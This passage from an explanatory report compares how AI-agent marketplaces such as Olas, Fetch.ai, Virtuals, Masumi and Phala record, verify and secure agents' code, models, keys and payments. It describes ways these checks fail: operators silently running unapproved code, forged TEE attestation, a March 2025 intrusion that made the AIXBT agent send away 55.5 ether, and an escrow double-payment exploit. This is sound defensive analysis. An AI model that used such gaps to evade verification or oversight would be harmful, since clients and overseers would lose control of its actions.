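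SingularityNET's code repository lists three successive registries on Ethereum's main network, each at a different address. Replacing a contract this way is easier to notice than upgrading one behind a fixed address, but old client software may keep reading an outdated registry.

Anyone who reads the registry directly sees every listed service. The marketplace website shows only "a curated set" of them, according to SingularityNET's developer portal. A client who uses the website therefore relies on the organisation's selection. The portal doesn't give the selection criteria or mention whether anyone rechecks a service after its provider changes the model. Some of this documentation is several years old, so details such as field names may have changed.

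### Olas: a record of each version

Olas, formerly called Autonolas, records much more about an agent's software.

| Question | Olas | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What is public? | Components, agents and services, with hashes that lead to their code | In use |
| Who can change an agent? | Developers and owners can add version hashes; an owner can amend a service's settings before operators join | In use |
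| What can a client verify? | The published files and the signers of the shared account | In use |
| | The software on the operators' machines | Not described |
| Are there ratings or stakes? | A score for completed tasks | In use |
| | Operators' deposits, in an amount the owner sets | Optional |
| What follows tampering? | The other agents in the service can vote to take a deposit | Optional |

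An Olas developer builds an agent from components, which are pieces of code such as a skill or a connection to an outside system. A blueprint combines components with settings. Clients hire a service, which consists of one or more running copies of blueprints. Each component, blueprint and service has its own ownership token. According to the Autonolas whitepaper, the token holds the hash of a metadata file, which holds the hash of the code.

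Suppose the developer of the auditor's component for checking withdrawals corrects a mistake. The developer stores the new code and adds its hash to the component's token, which also keeps the old hash, so a client can compare the current version with the one that reviewers rated. The client should start from the service, whose settings can specify the exact version of every part, and follow the hashes down to the components. Starting from a component is less reliable because its token may be out of date. Each update costs a blockchain fee, so Autonolas suggests keeping only the service's hash current to save money.

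Olas states that its protocol can "unambiguously represent the actual software/system composition on-chain". According to the whitepaper's appendix, however, the protocol "has no means of validating anything off-chain". The two statements are compatible only if the first refers to what the owner has declared. The registry can record exactly which components the owner listed, but it cannot show that an operator has loaded them.

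Autonolas expects rewards to keep the declarations accurate. Code with a wrong hash is unusable, so its developer earns nothing from it. This gives developers a good reason to avoid broken links, but it does not deter a developer whose working code hides flaws, or an operator who quietly runs different code.

**The immutable core.** Holders of locked OLAS tokens govern the protocol by voting. Olas' *Technical overview* explains that they can pause new registrations or change their rules, but cannot alter existing entries or stop owners from transferring them. A majority of voters therefore can't rewrite the auditor's listing.

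The voters have more control over the contracts around this core, and can replace those through which owners create and manage services. Immunefi, which runs Olas's bug bounty programme, lists the marketplace and reputation contracts as upgradeable. The rules governing a client's job and an agent's score could therefore change while the agent's registry entry stays the same. A group of trusted people can also make urgent changes without a vote, after a minimum delay.

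### Several operators and one account

Olas can divide control of a service among several operators. A service starts as follows:

1. The owner sets the number of copies, the deposit for each copy, and how many signatures the shared account needs.
2. Operators register their copies and lock the deposits.
3. When every place is full, the owner creates the shared account, with the copies' addresses as its signers.
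4. The operators start their copies. The copies agree on each action before enough of them sign it.

Each copy holds only the small amount it needs for blockchain fees. The service's own money stays in the shared account.

The design normally tolerates dishonesty in up to a third of the copies. With four copies and an account that needs three signatures, one dishonest operator cannot stop the service or take its money. Two can stop the service by refusing to sign, and three can empty the account. If each operator independently has a 10% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least two are dishonest is about 5.2%, and the chance that at least three are is 0.37%. With a single operator, the chance of either harm would be 10%.

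Independence is hard to establish, though. The whitepaper allows one operator to run several copies. Olas' *Manage the life cycle of a service* requires each copy's address to be different from its operator's and not in use by another service, but one person can create any number of addresses. A client would have to identify the operators by other means, such as credentials, before it could rely on the calculation.

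The arrangement also works better for jobs where honest copies can easily agree on an answer. Autonolas describes a service that reports the price of Bitcoin, in which each copy looks up the price, the copies agree on an estimate, and one of them posts it. But honest copies of an auditing agent would write different reports, for the same reasons that two runs of one model are hard to compare. They could instead vote on each suspected flaw, or check a report that one of them had written. If all four copies use the same model supplier and it swaps the model, they would all agree on the substitute's answer.

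Once an Autonolas service is running, its life cycle allows the owner only to terminate it. The owner then releases the operators' deposits, and the service returns to its first stage, where the owner can change its settings. A client watching the blockchain would see each of these steps. But termination also gives the owner control of the shared account and any money in it. By default, Autonolas assumes that owners are honest. An owner who wants to give up this power can put the assets in escrow or hold the service through a contract with limited functions, but Autonolas treats both as outside its protocol.

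**Deposits.** In Autonolas, a copy that notices misconduct can accuse the copy responsible, and if a majority agrees, the accused operator loses part of its deposit. This should work against one dishonest operator in a group, but a dishonest majority could acquit itself and presumably punish an honest accuser. Autonolas considers outside monitors as an alternative but notes that they can detect only what is visible from outside the service. It also leaves open how far one detection system could serve different kinds of service.

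The whitepaper lists forfeited deposits as a minor source of income for the protocol's treasury. It describes no payment from them to the client, so clients cannot count on them as compensation.

The currency of a deposit also matters because it can lose value. Shen and colleagues followed a group of AI-agent projects from April 2025 to September 2026 and found that the median project that survived with a market price kept only 21.8% of its value. If a marketplace takes deposits in its own token and that token falls as much, a $500 deposit would be worth $109 after seventeen months. A deposit in a currency tied to the dollar avoids this problem.

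### Hiring through the Olas marketplace

Olas also has a marketplace where agents called mechs sell services to other agents. According to Olas' *Mechs*, the client stores its request on IPFS and posts the request's hash to the marketplace contract, usually with a payment. The mech fetches the request, runs the tool that the client chose, stores the answer on IPFS and posts the answer's hash.

This leaves a good record of what the client asked and what the mech returned, which would help in a dispute. But it's a poor way to send unreleased code, because anyone who sees the public hash can fetch the file, so the firm would have to encrypt its program for the mech first. A mech can also accept requests over an ordinary web connection, if its operator has set one up.

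To change a tool, the mech's operator stops the mech, edits the tool and runs a command that recalculates the hashes and stores the new files on IPFS. A separate command puts the new metadata hash on the blockchain. An operator who follows these steps leaves a record of every version, but a dishonest one could skip the last command and restart the mech with edited code. The documentation describes no check that would prevent this.

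Even an accurate record of a tool can miss a change in the code it runs. Olas's example settings for a tool specify version 0.5.3 of one software library and version 2.20.0 *or later* of another. If the second library's author publishes a malicious update, a fresh installation could load it without any change to the tool's settings or hash. Owners can reduce this risk by specifying an exact version of every library.

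If the chosen mech misses the client's deadline, the marketplace lets another available mech take over the job. This is convenient for someone who wants a quick prediction, but the firm might spend days checking one auditor and then receive the report from one it hasn't checked. The firm should confirm which mech delivered the report, and encrypt its code so that only the chosen mech can read it.

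Each mech has a score, called Karma, based on the tasks it completes and fails. Olas describes a high score as a sign of trustworthiness "under honest participation assumptions". Karma is fairly direct evidence of whether a mech delivers, but weak evidence of quality, because a mech that answers every request on time with a bad audit still completes its tasks.

Some mechs also appear in the ERC-8004 registry. QuickNode's *Agent #100* shows the registration file of one such mech, on Base. The file lists "reputation" as the only basis for trust, contains no code hash, and gives a page on Olas's website as the service address. A domain check would therefore confirm only that the page belongs to Olas. A client who wants the version history has to look in Olas's registry.

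### Fetch.ai, Virtuals and Masumi

These platforms concentrate on helping clients to find and pay agents. Their public records contain less about the software.

| Question | Fetch.ai's Agentverse | Virtuals | Masumi |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is public? | The agent's address, service addresses and message formats (in use) | A profile with job offers, data sources and wallet addresses (in use) | Description, web address, price, author and a version label (in use) |
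| Who can change the listing? | The holder of the agent's key (in use) | Not described | The holder of the agent's payment wallet can add or remove it (in use) |
| What can a client verify? | That the agent controls its key (in use) | Not described | That the service is online (in use) |
| Are there ratings or stakes? | Stakes not described | A record of completed transactions (in use) | Not described |
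| What follows tampering? | Not described | An evaluator may reject the job (optional) | Not described |

**Fetch.ai** and Olas are related, since Autonolas traces its agent framework to one that its co-founder David Minarsch helped create at Fetch.ai. In the design in place by 2025, Fetch.ai agents register in the Almanac, a contract on the company's own blockchain. An agent's address comes from its public key, and its entry lapses unless the agent renews it. This removes abandoned agents, which ERC-8004 does not do. The entry also contains hashes of the message formats that the agent accepts. As with SingularityNET's "model" hash, these would not change if the agent switched to a completely different model that used the same formats.

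Agentverse is the service where owners list agents and clients search for them. An owner can also run an agent on Fetch.ai's servers. Clients then have a known business to hold responsible, but they lose some of the independence that a decentralised market is meant to provide.

**Virtuals** had more than 16,000 agents by early 2026, according to RNWY, which sells a competing approach to agent identity. People can buy and sell tokens tied to individual agents. RNWY objects that this makes agents financial assets without giving them lasting identities. A token's price reflects what investors expect to earn, so the firm should not treat it as a rating. For jobs, Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol offers the escrow and optional evaluation described in the previous section.

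**Masumi** keeps its listings on the Cardano blockchain. Masumi's *Registry* explains that each listing is a token in the agent's payment wallet, and that the owner deletes the listing by destroying the token. An owner who loses access to the wallet can't delete the listing. Someone who steals the wallet's key gets both the agent's money and its listing. An ERC-8004 agent has the same weakness if its owner never set up a separate wallet.

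As of October 2025, Masumi's *Registry Metadata Standard* had no field for a hash of the agent's code, prompt or model, so an owner could describe an agent as version 2.0 and change it the next day. Masumi's claim that the standard "ensures users can verify the legitimacy" of a service is too strong, because a client can verify what the author wrote but not whether it is true. Masumi does check that listed services are online, but a malicious agent would pass that check as easily as an honest one.

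### Phala connects the approved version to the agent's keys

Phala runs other people's programs in TEEs, so it provides a host rather than a full marketplace. Its open-source system, dstack, works in roughly this way:

1. The owner writes a settings file that lists the programs the agent needs, and approves the file's hash in a smart contract.
2. An Intel TDX machine starts the agent and includes the hash of its settings file in the measurement.
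3. A separate key service, which also runs in a TEE, checks the attestation and looks up the hash in the contract.
4. If the contract approves the hash, the service gives the agent its keys.

Olas's registry can show that an owner approved a version, but an operator can ignore that approval. With dstack, a host that starts an unapproved program does not get the keys, so it cannot sign as the agent or read the agent's encrypted files. The owner has to approve each new hash, which leaves a public record of updates. The owner can let a group approve updates instead, or add a waiting period.

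Like other attestation, the protection doesn't cover a program that the settings file names only by a movable label, a prompt that the agent downloads later without checking its hash, or a model on another company's server.

Forged attestation would be particularly damaging here because a host that could make a TDX machine sign a false measurement, as DDRop demonstrated, might get the agent's real keys from the key service. It could then impersonate the agent from any machine.

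### What has gone wrong in practice

The best-documented payment failure involved the Agent Commerce Protocol on 2 March 2026. BlockSec's *Weekly Web3 Security Incident Roundup* (2026) puts the loss at about $58,000. BlockSec does not name the company behind the contract, but Shen and colleagues attribute the protocol to Virtuals.

The escrow contract was supposed to record how much it had already paid for each job. It added each payment to a temporary copy of the job's record and never saved the result, so the recorded total stayed at zero. The attacker exploited this in a single transaction:

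1. The attacker borrowed 97,000 USDC through a flash loan, which the borrower has to repay within the same transaction.
2. It created a job, paid the money into escrow and acted as the provider too.
3. It moved the job to "completed", and the contract automatically paid the provider.
4. It called another function to claim payment for the same job, and the contract paid again.

BlockSec doesn't explain why the loss was smaller than the second payment. A 20% fee on both payments would account for it, since 2 × 0.8 × 97,000 − 97,000 = 58,200.

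Nobody had tampered with an agent, and checking a model or prompt would not have helped. The second payment presumably came from other users' money in escrow. An escrow contract protects the client from the provider but exposes the client to mistakes in the contract. The firm can reduce this risk by keeping only one stage's payment in escrow at a time.

In an earlier incident, in March 2025, an intruder did get into an agent's control panel. The agent was AIXBT, a market-commentary agent that RNWY lists among the best known on Virtuals. The intruder queued two replies that made it send away 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. AIXBT's name and wallet did not change, so a client who checked only its identity would have noticed nothing. A spending cap outside the agent's control would have limited the loss.

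Olas's contracts have been tested publicly, but its agents have not. Code4rena's *Olas Findings & Analysis Report* (2026) covers a competition in which researchers examined 40 smart contracts between 22 January and 9 February 2026. They found 11 high-severity and 12 medium-severity vulnerabilities. One high-severity vulnerability was in a check meant to block trades at manipulated prices. The check always passed because it compared the current price with an average calculated from that same price. The first four high-severity findings all concern such price checks, which protect the protocol's own funds rather than agents' listings.

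The competition excluded problems already known from V12, an AI auditing tool, or from earlier audits. V12 and those audits had therefore missed all 23 vulnerabilities, which supports the earlier advice that the firm should get a second audit from an unrelated party.

The competition's scope left two gaps for clients. Code4rena's *Olas audit details* (2026) describes the organisation governing Olas as "always considered trusted", so participants did not examine what a hostile majority could do. The list of contracts also left out the marketplace and Karma contracts, which a mech's clients rely on most. Immunefi's reward programme covers these contracts but pays at most $5,000 for a bug. Exploiting a flaw worth $58,000, like the one in the Agent Commerce Protocol, would earn the finder more than eleven times as much as reporting it.

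There seems to be no published case in which one of these six platforms caught an operator running the wrong model or prompt and took its stake. Without such cases, it is hard to know whether cheating is rare, penalties deter it, or nobody detects it.

### Which parts of an agent the platforms protect

| Part | SingularityNET | Olas | Fetch.ai | Virtuals | Masumi | Phala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
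| Model weights | Not described | Not described for outside models | Not described | Not described | Not described | Measured if the approved files fix them |
| System prompt | Not described | Hashed if it is in the published files | Not described | Not described | Not described | Measured if the approved files fix it |
| Code | Only the request format is hashed | Hashed, but the host can ignore the hash | Only the message formats are hashed | Not described | Version label only | Measured at launch |
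| Tools and skills | Not described | Hashed, except for outside services and loosely specified libraries | Not described | Not described | Not described | Measured if they are in the approved files |
| Memory | Not described | Copies agree on shared data | Not described | Not described | Not described | Encrypted against the host |
| Keys | Not described | Several copies must sign to spend | The agent's own key | Not described | The owner guards the wallet | Only approved software receives them |
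| Owner | Organisation on the blockchain | Token history on the blockchain | The key holder | Wallet address in the profile | Token in the payment wallet | Owner of the approval contract |

Most of the platforms record who controls a listing and where to send payment. These are the easiest items to protect because they already are, or can easily become, blockchain entries. Only Olas and Phala tie a listing to particular code, and only Phala describes a way to stop a host from using the agent's keys with different code. Olas better protects a service's money, because several operators would have to cooperate to take it.

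The model, prompt and memory have the least protection, which is a serious weakness for the firm because a change to any of them could make the auditor miss a flaw. No platform in the table describes a standard way for clients to verify a model that the agent rents from another company.

A marketplace designer could combine the two stronger approaches by giving each of several independent operators a TEE that releases its key only to the approved version. An attacker could not empty the shared account with just one forged attestation. Each agent would need several protected machines, which makes sense for an agent that manages a large fund but not for one that sells answers for a cent each.

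The firm can use any of these platforms to find an auditor, but most of its protection has to come from its own contract. On SingularityNET, Fetch.ai, Virtuals or Masumi, it should ask the owner for a signed manifest, because the listing does not include one. On Olas, it can take the file hashes from the registry and ask for evidence that the operators are running those files. On Phala, it should read the approved settings file and check what the agent can still load from outside.
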